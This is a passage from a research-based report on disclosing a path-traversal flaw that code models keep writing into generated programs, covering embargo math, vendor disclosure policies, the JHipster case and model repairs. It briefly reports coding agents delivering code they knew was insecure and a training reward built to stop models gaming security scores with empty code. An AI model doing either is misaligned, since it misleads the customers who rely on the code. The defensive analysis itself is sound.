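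By then the embargo had probably already failed. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt came about three days before the leak, when the PHP Foundation believed the disclosure was going well. An attacker who finds a flaw independently does not have to tell anyone, so the people keeping it secret often learn late that someone else has found it.

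People have drawn opposite conclusions from the speed with which AI turns hints into attacks. Anil Madhavapeddy, whose article is the subject of InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), argues that this speed makes embargoes less effective and that projects need to patch and release faster. Bagnall had pointed out on oss-security in May that a published patch is a hint. If an unskilled attacker can now ask a model to turn a patch into an attack, it becomes more important for everyone to patch on the same day, which requires some secrecy beforehand. Both are right about a program such as Samba. A short embargo that ends with a simultaneous release satisfies both, and the Linux distributions' list provides roughly this.

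### New deadlines in late 2026

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the flaws its models find in other people's software. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026), it cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. The new deadlines apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. From then on, Anthropic will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30, and will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, instead of 45.

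Anthropic says its old policy assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that someone else is unlikely to find the same flaw. It now sees rediscovery more often, and models can help write fixes. These reasons are consistent with what the maintainers described, but the company did not publish a rediscovery rate. It also said that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic therefore did not strictly enforce its previous deadline, and it may not strictly enforce the new one.

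The policy makes exceptions for flaws that nobody can fix quickly because the repair requires a change to a technical specification or the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure. In these cases, Anthropic will agree on a schedule with the vendor. The existing seven-day limit still applies to flaws under active attack. The policy does not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed.

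A recurring flaw nearly fits the exception for software that is hard to update. A model can write a path check without any change to a specification, but someone has to repair each existing program separately, and most owners don't know their programs need repair. Anthropic's reason for the shorter deadline also applies, because anyone can use the models that repeat the flaw. The policy does not settle which consideration should prevail, because it covers the flaws Anthropic reports to others, not those its models write.

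OpenAI's plan of October 2026, which came out of the PHP work, puts more weight on preparation than on a fixed number of days. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw, build a fix and use frontier models to look for ways around it. They then tell the organisations best placed to protect others, so that a hosting company can test a temporary defence, for example, or a security company can write rules that block the attack. Government agencies are told next, then a wider group of distributors and operators, and after the release everyone helps with installation. How early an organisation is told depends on whether it protects others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe.

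Zorz reports that teams following the plan would reconsider the date if the flaw leaks, someone exploits it, a public patch reveals it, or slow repairs increase the danger to users. OpenAI has not set the length of the embargo and has asked maintainers and operators how long it should be. A deadline chosen for the sake of secrecy can easily leave too little time for the repair. Under Anthropic's new policy, a critical flaw reported on 11 August would have been due for publication on 10 September, almost six weeks before PHP had a patch, unless PHP had qualified for an exception.

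Red Hat's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) defends a process run by people, and argues that human trust is still needed even though AI can quickly find flaws and write attacks. MuyLinux's Spanish article of the same title, *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), lists the work that still needs experts: checking that a finding is real, judging its actual effect, writing a reliable fix and telling operators what to do.

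Red Hat sells tested and supported open-source software, so it benefits when customers value this kind of work. But Fox's argument about who should do the work is sound, and it does not conflict with Lang's report of duplicates from inside the same company. The duplicates limit how long those people have to do it. However quickly a model could write the missing check for the researcher's flaw, a person still has to judge whether an instance is exploitable and explain it to a shopkeeper.

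### What carries over to a flaw that a model keeps writing

Bachmeyer's central assumption is that a language model will give similar results to people who ask it similar questions. He was writing about models that search for bugs, but the same property leads code models to repeat flaws. The maintainers' warning about silent attackers also applies to these repeated flaws, as does the point that a hint is easy to turn into an attack.

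The measurements are harder to transfer here. The Linux kernel, Samba and PHP are important programs that many skilled people study. Few of those people will ever look at the shopkeeper's booking site, so its flaw may be much less likely to be found on a given day than one in Samba. But many such sites have the same flaw, and someone can find it without looking at any of them, by asking the model for an unpacking function and reading the code it returns.

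Rediscovery would also be harder to notice. Samba's team can recognise duplicates because all the reports go to it. If one visitor tells the shopkeeper about the flaw in his upload page and another tells a teacher about the same flaw in a homework portal, each owner gets one report of what seems to be an isolated mistake. Only the platform, the model's developer or a coordinator might see both reports, so the researcher can't conclude from a lack of duplicates that nobody else knows.

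Bachmeyer's remedy of working in public doesn't help much with a flaw that a code model repeats. Working in public speeds up a Samba patch because volunteers can read and improve the code. A model's training and a platform's instructions usually belong to private companies, so outsiders who learned of the flaw could do little except check their own programs or attack other people's.

### How long the secret is likely to last

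A simple formula shows how much the number of programs matters. If other people find a flaw independently at an average rate of r per day, the probability that it is still secret after T days is

P(T) = exp(−rT)

If the flaw in one program is rediscovered at a rate of r = 0.0005 per day, rT is 0.045 over 90 days, and the flaw stays private with a probability of 96%. The chance of rediscovery in a year is about 17%, a little below the 22% that one of the older studies found for Android. A 90-day embargo makes good sense at this rate.

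Suppose that 170 programs have the flaw, the number Palmer and Low counted in Lovable's showcase, and that each attracts finders at the same rate. Independent rates add, so the combined rate is 170 × 0.0005 = 0.085 per day, or one new finder every 12 days on average. The probability that the secret lasts 30 days is exp(−2.55), or about 8%. For 90 days it is exp(−7.65), or about 0.05%.

The table compares these results with two others. One uses Bagnall's estimate for Samba. He gave no period, so the calculation assumes that a third of the bugs get a second finder within 90 days, which makes r = −ln(2/3) ÷ 90, or about 0.0045. The other again uses 170 programs, but each attracts finders at a tenth of the first rate.

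| Case | Combined rate per day | Still secret after 7 days | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, r = 0.0005 | 0.0005 | over 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| One program, Samba's estimate over 90 days | 0.0045 | 97% | 87% | 82% | 67% |
| 170 programs, r = 0.00005 each | 0.0085 | 94% | 77% | 68% | 47% |
| 170 programs, r = 0.0005 each | 0.085 | 55% | 8% | 2% | 0.05% |

Anthropic's change makes a clear difference for a single program that many people study. With Samba's estimate, reducing the embargo from 90 days to 30 raises the chance that the flaw stays secret from 67% to 87%. For 170 programs at the original rate, 30 days is far too long, and only an embargo of about a week gives the flaw a better than even chance of staying secret.

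The formula depends on two assumptions, the first being that people find the flaw independently. But a new scanner or a conference talk might lead several people to it in the same week. Clustered discoveries leave longer gaps between clusters, so the chance of keeping the secret for 30 days would be higher than 8%, although several people would then find the flaw at about the same time.

The second assumption, probably the weaker of the two, is that finding one instance reveals the pattern. A customer who notices that the booking site mishandles an archive may report it without ever thinking about code models. If only one finder in ten recognises the pattern, the combined rate falls to 0.0085, as in the third row of the table. The same correction applies if only one finder in ten is hostile, because honest finders do no damage unless they leak the flaw. If both are true, the rate falls to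 0.00085, and there is about a 93% chance that no attacker learns of the flaw this way within 90 days.

However, people can recognize a repeated flaw quickly. Palmer went from finding one flawed site to scanning Lovable's showcase in about a day, and a second person who found the flaw disclosed it publicly 24 days after Palmer's first email. One case can't establish a rate, but 24 days is closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

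The formula is too optimistic because it leaves out people who discover the flaw by asking the model for code, and because it treats the number of programs as fixed although the model keeps writing new ones. If the number starts at 170 and grows by five a day, it averages 245 over 30 days, and the chance that the flaw stays secret drops from 8% to about 2.5%. Stopping the model from repeating the flaw in new programs therefore helps keep it secret, in addition to protecting future customers.

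The 8% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured r for generated programs. The researcher can still use the formula to see which facts would change her decision. The most important are how many programs have the flaw and how easily a stranger would connect two of them.

### Owners who can't repair quickly

The low chance of keeping the flaw secret doesn't by itself justify publishing it immediately. Publishing reveals the flaw to every attacker, including the many who would never have found it, and the shopkeeper can't respond like a large company. He has no security staff, may have lost touch with whoever set up the site, and may not read security news.

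Even professionals struggled when the PHP patches came out early. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had arrived. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Owners of generated programs would struggle more because they have no version number to check.

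The choice between waiting and publishing can be written as a comparison. Let p be the probability that no attacker knows of the flaw yet. Let H be the harm per day that publication would cause in that case, and W the harm per day that a warning would prevent if an attacker already knows. Waiting another day is better as long as

pH > (1 − p)W, which is the same as p > W ÷ (H + W)

If publication would do four times as much harm as a warning would prevent, she should wait until p falls to 20%. That takes about 19 days with 170 programs at the original rate, pessimistically assuming that every other finder is an attacker. If the two harms are equal, the wait is about 8 days. If owners can do nothing with a warning, W is zero and she should keep waiting even when the secret is almost certainly lost.

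That last result is the strongest argument for long embargoes, but it holds only if owners can't protect themselves. In practice W is rarely zero, because an owner who can't repair an upload page can often switch it off, if he knows his site has one. If the platform repairs or blocks most of the flawed programs before publication, attackers have less to exploit and H falls. If the advisory includes a test that owners can run, W rises. Both changes move the best publication date earlier, so the researcher should use the embargo to make them.

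### One deadline or several

The simplest arrangement is to give every company the same deadline, such as 30 days. A coordinator can explain it in one sentence, and no company can complain that a competitor had longer. It also protects customers of slower companies, because nobody publishes before the common date.

But a single deadline suits none of the parties to a recurring flaw very well. The platform can act within days. If its customers request a hundred programs with an unpacking function each day, a recurrence rate of 40% adds 40 flawed programs a day. A platform that could have acted on day 7 but waits until day 30 lets the model write another 920. Retraining a model may take much longer than 30 days, although its developer can probably change the instructions in its own coding products sooner. A deadline makes little sense for the owners, because most of them won't know about it.

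Bagnall makes a similar point about ordinary software. Some engineers he works with seem to plan upgrades of large cloud systems full time, while their own workstations update automatically. He doubts that projects deployed so differently should all have the same security process.

It is better to set separate dates for action and keep one date for publication. A schedule for the missing path check might look like this:

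| Day | Who acts | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researcher | She reports the pattern to the coordinator, the four model developers and the platform, and tells the shopkeeper about his own site only |
| 7 | Platform | New programs include the path check, through an added instruction or an automatic test |
| 21 | Platform | It has repaired the hosted programs it can repair and has written to the owners of the others |
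| 30 | Model developers | Each has changed its own coding products or told the coordinator when it will |
| 30 | Coordinator and researcher | They publish the flaw, a way to test for it and temporary protection |
| 60 | Researcher | She publishes the malicious archive and the full set of requests |

Nobody has tried this schedule, and the numbers are debatable. The first date is early because, in the worst case in the table, the secret has only about an even chance of lasting a week, and each further day adds flawed programs. The change on day 7 also gives a hint about the flaw, because anyone who compares programs from before and after it can see the new check.

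The letters to owners should go out late and close together. Even if each of the 170 owners has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them do is only about 18%. A letter can describe the problem in the owner's program without mentioning the model, so a leak would reveal less. Even so, the coordinator should assume that the secret will not last long after the letters arrive, probably nine days at most.

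The advisory is published on day 30, whether or not the models have changed. By then the platform has stopped adding flawed programs, and people who use the models directly can follow the advisory. Holding back the malicious archive for another 30 days follows the practice of Project Zero and Anthropic. This may delay people who would only copy a finished attack, though a skilled attacker can still build the archive from the description.

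Separate dates have two drawbacks. The platform learns early which of its suppliers' models write insecure code, and it may be tempted to tell its customers or use the information against a supplier. A slow party can also delay those that depend on it. If the platform misses day 21, the owners lose most of their notice. The coordinator should then write to as many owners as it can reach, and extend the publication date only if the platform is making repairs and can say when it will finish. An acknowledgement alone, like the one Lovable sent Palmer, would not justify an extension.

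The researcher should agree in advance on which events would lead to earlier publication, including clear evidence of an attack and a public leak. If there is clear evidence of an attack, the seven days in Anthropic's policy are a reasonable upper limit. If only one owner's flaw has leaked, publication can wait, but if someone has connected it to the models, the coordinator should publish the temporary protection the same day.

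A second report is harder to interpret. ROI AI regards duplicates as a sign that a flaw deserves priority, while Bachmeyer thinks they may be a reason to drop the embargo. For a recurring flaw, the right response depends on what the second person has noticed. Someone who reports one more missing path check has only added an instance, whereas someone who reports that the model leaves out the check has found the secret. If that happens on day 10, a rough estimate of the rate is one finder every ten days, and at that rate the chance of another 30 days without a further finder is about 5%. The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from a single event, but the coordinator would still have little reason to keep the original date and should ask the platform how soon it can write to the owners.

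## Repairing the model and what that leaves unrepaired

Under the proposed schedule, the platform would stop producing the flaw by day 7 and the model developers would act by day 30. Both steps repair the model but leave the shopkeeper's upload page unchanged. Tools that generate code from fixed templates had the same limitation long before code models existed, and one well-documented case shows that it remains even when the generator is easy to fix.

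### A generator with a template

JHipster is an open-source tool that generates web applications. Until September 2019, the applications it generated contained a small class, RandomUtil, which produced the secret token in a password-reset link. The class used a library function whose random numbers are not safe for security purposes. According to OSV's *JHipster Kotlin using insecure source of randomness `RandomStringUtils` before v1.2.0*, someone who obtains one reset token can calculate the tokens that the server will issue next, request a reset for another person's account and take it over. Attack code had been public since March 2018. OSV's *CVE-2019-16303* (2019) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

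The disclosure went smoothly. Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer, found the flaw, and a JHipster developer fixed it within a couple of hours. Version 6.3.0, released on 13 September 2019, generates a class that uses SecureRandom, Java's random number generator for security purposes.

But the new version changed only the template. JHipster copies the class into the owner's project, and that copy stays the same until the owner replaces it. In its release notice, JHipster (2019) told owners to replace the old file with the new one. JHipster also has a command that upgrades a whole project, but the owner has to run it. An edition of the tool for the Kotlin programming language had the same flaw and was not fixed until June 2020, nine months later.

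In July 2020 Leitschuh estimated that GitHub still held as many as 14,600 vulnerable applications, according to The Daily Swig's *Nearly 4,000 pull requests were issued to fix dependant projects*. He and his colleagues then used a program to open 3,880 pull requests over 16 hours, each proposing a repair that the application's owner could review and accept. Leitschuh (2020) notes in *Bulk Security Pull Request Generator* that each pull request preserved the file's original style.

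Leitschuh and Way, in *Scaling the Security Researcher to Eliminate OSS Vulnerabilities Once and for All*, later reported that owners had merged 2.3% of the pull requests. Their table counts 3,467 pull requests, not 3,880, so owners merged about 80. Some owners may have changed the file themselves, and many of the projects were probably abandoned or only for practice, so the share of working applications that remained vulnerable may be lower than the figure suggests. Still, nearly all of the owners were offered a finished patch and did not merge it.

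### What differs with a code model

The vulnerable JHipster copies were easy to recognise because they all came from the same template. GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, has a rule for this one flaw, *Detect JHipster Generator Vulnerability CVE-2019-16303*, and GitHub rates its precision "very-high" for that reason. A code model varies the unpacking function, so a scanner has no fixed text to search for and the developer can't publish one replacement file.

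A JHipster project keeps using the version that generated it until the owner upgrades. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, as probably happened when Churilov requested one DeepSeek version and got output from a later one. The owner of a generated program often has no record of which version produced it.

The third difference matters most for the repair. Editing a template changes the output for everyone who uses the new version. No single line in a model causes it to leave out the path check, so a developer can only make the omission less likely. The researcher's 40% rate might fall to 15% or 4%.

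One clean program after a repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked, because a flaw can return in one run and not in an identical one. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 public applications that people had built by describing them to an AI agent, a model that can edit files and run commands. They selected 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They repeated this three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. In 22% of the groups of three identical runs, the flaw came back in some runs but not in others.

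### Further training

A developer can train the model further so that it writes secure code more often. One danger is that the model will learn to write less code, because an empty function has no vulnerabilities.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, designed a method called SecCoderX around this problem. They prepared 24,000 programming requests likely to produce particular weaknesses. The model answers them during training, and a second model judges whether each answer contains the weakness. The answer then receives a reward:

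r = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + S)

F is 1 if the answer has the right format. V is 2 if the second model finds the code secure and 0 if not. L compares the length of the new code with the length of the original model's code. It is 1 if the new code is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, and falls as low as −2 outside that range. S measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

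A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. An insecure program of normal length scores 2, and an empty but correctly formatted answer scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. The model therefore scores highest when it keeps the original program and adds the missing check.

The measured gains were small. Wu, Du and their co-authors report an improvement of about 10%, relative to the starting score, in code that is both secure and working. For the largest of their three models, with 7 billion parameters, that score rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. Its security score alone rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, so it still failed almost half of the security tests.

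Earlier methods had worse side effects. In the same tests, ProSec and SafeCoder reduced the combined score by 14% to 54%, mostly because the retrained models wrote more code that did not work. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend SafeCoder's kind of training for log injection and a similar weakness in web headers, where the secure version differs only by removing line breaks. They say SafeCoder preserves functionality, but the SecCoderX results contradict this. A developer who takes their advice should measure both security and functionality.

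In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) reward individual tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's output, instead of giving the whole program one score. This focuses training on the few tokens that make a program secure or insecure. They report substantially fewer vulnerabilities and better code overall. The approach should suit a flaw like the missing path check, which takes up only a line or two.

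These results don't show how well the largest commercial models would respond to further training, because SecCoderX's three models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters and belong to older generations. However much the training helps, it affects only code that the new version writes.

### Added instructions

Adding an instruction is much quicker, but the measured reductions range from almost nothing to more than half.

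*Broken by Default* (2026) tested the effect of telling models to apply security best practices and write production-ready code, using 50 requests and five models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 68% to 70%, a difference of one program out of 50. Flaws in memory allocation hardly changed.

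Deng and colleagues got a larger effect from newer models. Their baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how often the original flaw came back when they changed one thing at a time.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7 |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0 |
| Agent has an added set of security-hardening instructions | 11.9 |
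| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9 |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8 |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7 |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5 |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2 |

The experiment covered 70 flaws, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the two large reductions probably aren't. The path check is one of what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, protections that a safe program needs but the customer doesn't ask for. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate for this group from 24.2% to 6.1%.

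The prompts in both experiments mentioned production-ready code, so the wording alone doesn't explain the different results. Newer models may follow such instructions better, and the experiments tested different kinds of flaws.

The detailed technical requests had the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues saw in the records of these runs that the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement. A platform that expands its customers' short requests into technical specifications might therefore make its programs less secure, and it should test that step before attributing the flaws to the model.

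### Old flaws as examples for new code

An added instruction doesn't change existing programs, and the flaws in those programs can make the instruction less effective. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure their existing code was.

In the first experiment, agents wrote 96 web services in folders that also held up to five unrelated services. Insecure services in the folder reduced the share of new ones that worked and passed the security tests by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with an empty folder. In the second, the team removed a piece of security-critical code from real C and C++ projects, asked agents to rewrite it, and tested the result with an input known to trigger the original flaw. Across 20 pairs of tasks, the share of secure results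 averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the experiment, also did much worse when the similar code was insecure.

The earlier test with 200 vulnerable functions found no significant copying. Sun and colleagues' second experiment may have found so much copying because the agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the task. Agents usually have to do the same when a customer returns to an existing program. If the shopkeeper asks for a page that restores backups, the agent may open the old upload page to see how the site unpacks files and copy its function, which lacks the check. The site then has two instances of the flaw, even though the platform had already repaired its instructions.

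Warning agents not to carry over bugs from existing code helped only some of them. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 with this warning did as well beside insecure services as in an empty folder, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. Telling agents to follow the project's style, a common request, doubled the loss for GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. The platform should therefore test its repair in existing projects as well as new ones.

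### Checks before delivery

A platform can also inspect the finished code and send it back if it has the flaw. How well this works depends on how the platform sets up the review. Asking the agent to review its own changes hardly helped in Deng and colleagues' experiment. But when Sun and colleagues gave agents their own flawed code and asked them to look for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. If a platform did this for every program and repaired every flaw it caught, a 40% recurrence rate would fall to about 12%. Sun and colleagues' experiment tested other kinds of flaws, so the result for path checks could be quite different.

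The platform also has to act on what the review finds. Deng and colleagues found that in 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or a warning. They recommend blocking the program until someone resolves the problem.

False alarms are a serious problem if the platform blocks flagged code, because they block safe code too. In tests on four sets of examples, the model that judges security in SecCoderX detected 81% of the vulnerable code, but about four in ten of its alarms were false. For the missing path check, the platform can do better by running each new upload page against the researcher's malicious archive and seeing where the files go. This takes longer than reading the code, but any file that lands outside the intended folder proves the flaw is there.

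Such a check can reach an existing program when its owner next publishes a change, if the platform examines the whole program, not just the new lines. Programs whose owners never update them stay as they are.

### Safer defaults and enforcement by the host

A platform can give the model a tested unpacking function to call, so that the model doesn't have to write its own. This approach can work well. In the CWEval results, Python's library forced programs to name a signing method, and nearly all of them did so safely. A starter project with secure code may also help. In Sun and colleagues' first experiment, secure neighbouring code raised the share of secure, working services by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

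If the platform copies the function into each customer's project, it repeats JHipster's design, and a later mistake in that function would be just as hard to correct. If the programs call a shared component that the platform maintains, one update can reach them all. Programs that already have their own unpacking function won't benefit from either arrangement unless someone rewrites them.

The company that hosts the programs can go further and make the dangerous behaviour impossible. Four large Java component repositories did this in January 2020. Many projects downloaded their components over HTTP, an unencrypted connection that let an attacker on the network replace them. The repositories announced that they would stop accepting HTTP around 15 January. Leitschuh and Way quote figures from Sonatype, which runs the largest of the four. HTTP accounted for 25% of its downloads in June 2019 and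 still for 20% in the month of the change, so the notice had achieved little. The switch-off ended the practice at those four repositories, but projects that still relied on HTTP could not download from them until somebody changed the address. Smaller repositories did not take part.

For the path check, a host could make every folder except the upload folder read-only for the part of the program that unpacks archives. The flaw would still be in the shopkeeper's code, but a malicious archive could no longer overwrite anything outside that folder. This is the only one of these repairs that reaches every hosted program without any action from its owner. It can also break programs that have a good reason to write elsewhere, so the host should first log the writes it would block and see which customers they affect. An owner who moves the program to another host loses this protection.

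### Models that people have downloaded

A developer can't apply any of these measures centrally to a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to download. It can withdraw a hosted model, as Google did with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it can't recall copies on other people's machines. For their 2026 study, Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 20 downloadable models, including DeepSeek V3 from December 2024, on a university cluster. A company that installed V3 for its programmers can likewise keep using it for as long as it likes.

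DeepSeek's flagship has since become much better at avoiding path traversal, but only people who install the newer version benefit. Some users may have reason not to upgrade, because DeepSeek's newest models got worse at avoiding another weakness, loading data files in a way that lets the files run code. Nearly all of the models' working samples for that weakness were insecure.

The developer can publish repaired weights and a clear warning on the old download page. Services that host downloadable models for others can make the repaired version their default and add their own instructions or checks, so the coordinator should ask them to. A private operator has to make all these changes alone. One advantage of downloadable weights is that the researcher can repeat her original test years later on exactly the same model.

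### Whether newer models write safer code

Developers can't count on waiting for the next release to solve the problem. The evidence on whether each generation of models writes much safer code than the last is mixed, and some of it comes from a company with an interest in the answer.

*LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), by the security company Veracode, reports that more than 100 models passed 56% of its security tests on average, virtually the same as a year earlier. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) says the latest round added 11 models, each tested on 80 tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%, and six of the 11 passed between 50% and 53%. Models that reason before answering passed 56%, compared with 51% for others, while size and specialisation in coding made almost no difference.

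Veracode sells tools that find and repair insecure code, and recommends some of them by name in its announcement, so a lack of progress is good for its business. An average over all the models it has tested would also change slowly even if new models were much better. But the individual scores support its main point. If six of the new models scored at most 53% and none of the others more than 68%, the 11 together can't average more than 60%. Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing* gives scores of 70% and above for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 reasoning models, so the best 2026 result did not improve on those.

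Santos de Moura and colleagues, who have no product to sell, found more progress. They followed seven families of models through three generations each. In every family, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code on the first attempt more often than the oldest. They also measured the share of attempts that worked but failed the security test. For OpenAI's models, this share fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but all of that improvement had come with GPT-5, whose share was slightly lower still. For Google's models, it hardly changed and was still 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they had become better at writing working code as well as more secure.

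The two sources disagree most clearly about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives a pass rate of 15%. On CWEval, OpenAI's newest flagship no longer produced the weakness, while both of Qwen's newest models still produced it in every working program. An average across models can hide differences this large. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. CWEval is older than most of the models, so some may have seen its tasks in training, which would exaggerate the improvement.

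Cheaper models need separate attention because platforms have a reason to use them. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared flagship models with smaller models of the same generation. In eight of the nine comparisons that showed a significant difference, the smaller model had the wider gap. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the rate was almost 14 points lower for the middle GPT-5.6 model than for the weakest, but the strongest did no better than the middle one.

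Newer models are therefore safer on the whole, but not reliably safer on any one weakness. A developer that promises an improvement "in the next release" has not yet repaired anything, so the researcher should ask for a result on her own test.

### Verifying a repair

She can begin by repeating her original test on the same product, with the same fifty requests and settings. Suppose two of fifty working programs now have the flaw, down from twenty. The Wilson interval is about 1% to 13%, well below the original 28% to 54%, so the repair has clearly lowered the rate.

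Fifty programs are too few to show that the flaw has nearly disappeared. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 7%. To lower that limit to 1%, she would need about 380 working programs with no failures. The cost is modest. Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 95,200 short programs from eight hosted models within a budget of $600, although whole applications cost more.

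She should also compare how many working programs the model produces before and after the repair. If the number falls from fifty to thirty because the model now refuses some requests or writes functions that fail, the recurrence rate may look better while customers are worse off. They may also switch to another model that still leaves out the check.

She next tests the model on the requests she withheld from the developers. If the rate falls to 4% on the original requests but stays at 30% on the withheld ones, the repair probably fits the original wording too closely. Some of the withheld requests should be short and non-technical, and others should contain detailed specifications, because that difference had a large effect in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

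The mistake can also survive in code for related tasks. A model may write code that checks paths when unpacking a zip file but still uses the file name unchecked when handling an ordinary upload, unpacking a different archive format or restoring backups through a web page. Each of these is a path traversal flaw that an attacker could exploit. The researcher should test several of these tasks in more than one programming language, and run part of the test inside an old project that still contains the flawed function.

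The developer and the platform need to repeat the whole test whenever the model changes. Because an old weakness can return in a new version, Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend comparing each new model with its predecessor for every type of weakness. A platform should also retest when it edits its instructions or switches to a cheaper model, because either change can undo the repair without a new release. An automatic monthly test would catch unannounced changes.

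### How many flawed programs remain

A verified repair slows the growth in flawed programs, but the total also depends on how many owners repair the ones they have. Let N be the number of flawed programs at the start, q the share of them that owners repair during the period, and a the number of new flawed programs per day. After T days the number that remain is

N(1 − q) + aT

Suppose there are 10,000 flawed programs, owners repair 14% of them within 90 days, and customers create 40 new ones every day. After 90 days, there are 10,000 − 1,400 + 3,600 = 12,200 flawed programs, 2,200 more than at the start.

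If customers request a hundred such programs a day on a platform, a model repair that immediately cuts the recurrence rate from 40% to 4% reduces new cases from 40 a day to 4. The number of cases that remain is then 10,000 − 1,400 + 360 = 8,960. The table adds two variations.

| Model repair | New flawed programs in 90 days | Flawed programs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 12,200 |
| Cuts new cases to 4 a day from the start | 360 | 8,960 |
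| Cuts new cases to 4 a day after 30 days | 1,440 | 10,040 |
| Stops all new cases from the start | 0 | 8,600 |

With 1,400 program repairs in 90 days, the number of flawed programs falls only if fewer than about 16 new ones appear each day. A model repair that halved the original rate of 40 a day would leave 20, so the total would still rise. The 30-day delay adds 1,080 flawed programs.

The calculation assumes that nobody repairs the new programs within the 90 days. It also counts programs rather than instances, so it misses the second copy that an agent may add to the shopkeeper's site.

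Without any model repair, owners would have to repair 46% of the original programs, instead of 14%, to reach the same 8,960. Repairing the model is clearly easier. But even a perfect, immediate model repair would leave the flaw in 8,600 programs, and the only ways to protect their users are to change those programs one by one or to have the host block the attack.

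## Finding the affected programs and getting them repaired

Someone has to find the affected programs before they can be repaired one by one. For an ordinary flaw, this search is mostly automated. A project keeps a list of the libraries it uses, and a tool compares their names and version numbers with published advisories and proposes upgrades. This works fairly well. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, cite a measurement in which projects accepted 65% of automated security updates and only 3% of the updates broke the build.

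The shopkeeper's unpacking function is part of his own code, so it isn't on any such list, and the tool may well report that his site has no known vulnerabilities. The tool misses many other flaws in generated programs for the same reason. Of the 200 applications that Deng and colleagues audited, 64% had broken access control, meaning users could see or do things they shouldn't. Each program has its own access rules, and a list of components can't show that they are wrong.

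### Four ways to search

| Method | Programs it can reach | What it misses | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code search | Programs whose owners have published the source code | Private code, which probably includes most small business sites | Few limits on reading published code, apart from the search service's terms |
| Static analysis rule | Any code the searcher already has | Versions of the flaw that the rule's author did not foresee | The same as for the code it examines |
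| Platform's own records | Every program on the platform, including private ones | Programs that customers have moved elsewhere | The platform's contract with its customers, and privacy law |
| Scan of live sites | Anything that answers on the public internet | Internal tools and pages behind a login | Computer misuse law |

Code search matches words, so it can find programs that unpack archives but can't identify which ones leave out the path check. Finding those requires a static analysis rule, which describes an insecure pattern for a scanner to look for.

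Writing a good rule is hard. Leitschuh and Way showed this with a related flaw, where a program that should confine a user to the folder "sam" also lets them into "samantha" because it checks only that the path starts with "sam". A simple text pattern catches the mistake when it is all on one line, but misses it if the programmer first stores a path in a variable. A slightly looser pattern raises a false alarm if the variable already ends with a slash, which prevents the mistake. Leitschuh and Way needed data-flow analysis, which follows a value from where the program creates it to where the program uses it.

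Detecting the missing path check also required following the order in which a program runs its steps. A safe program can stop with an error when a path leads outside the folder, or it can write the file only when the path is inside, with no error message. A rule that recognises only the first form will report the second as flawed, and a code model can produce either.

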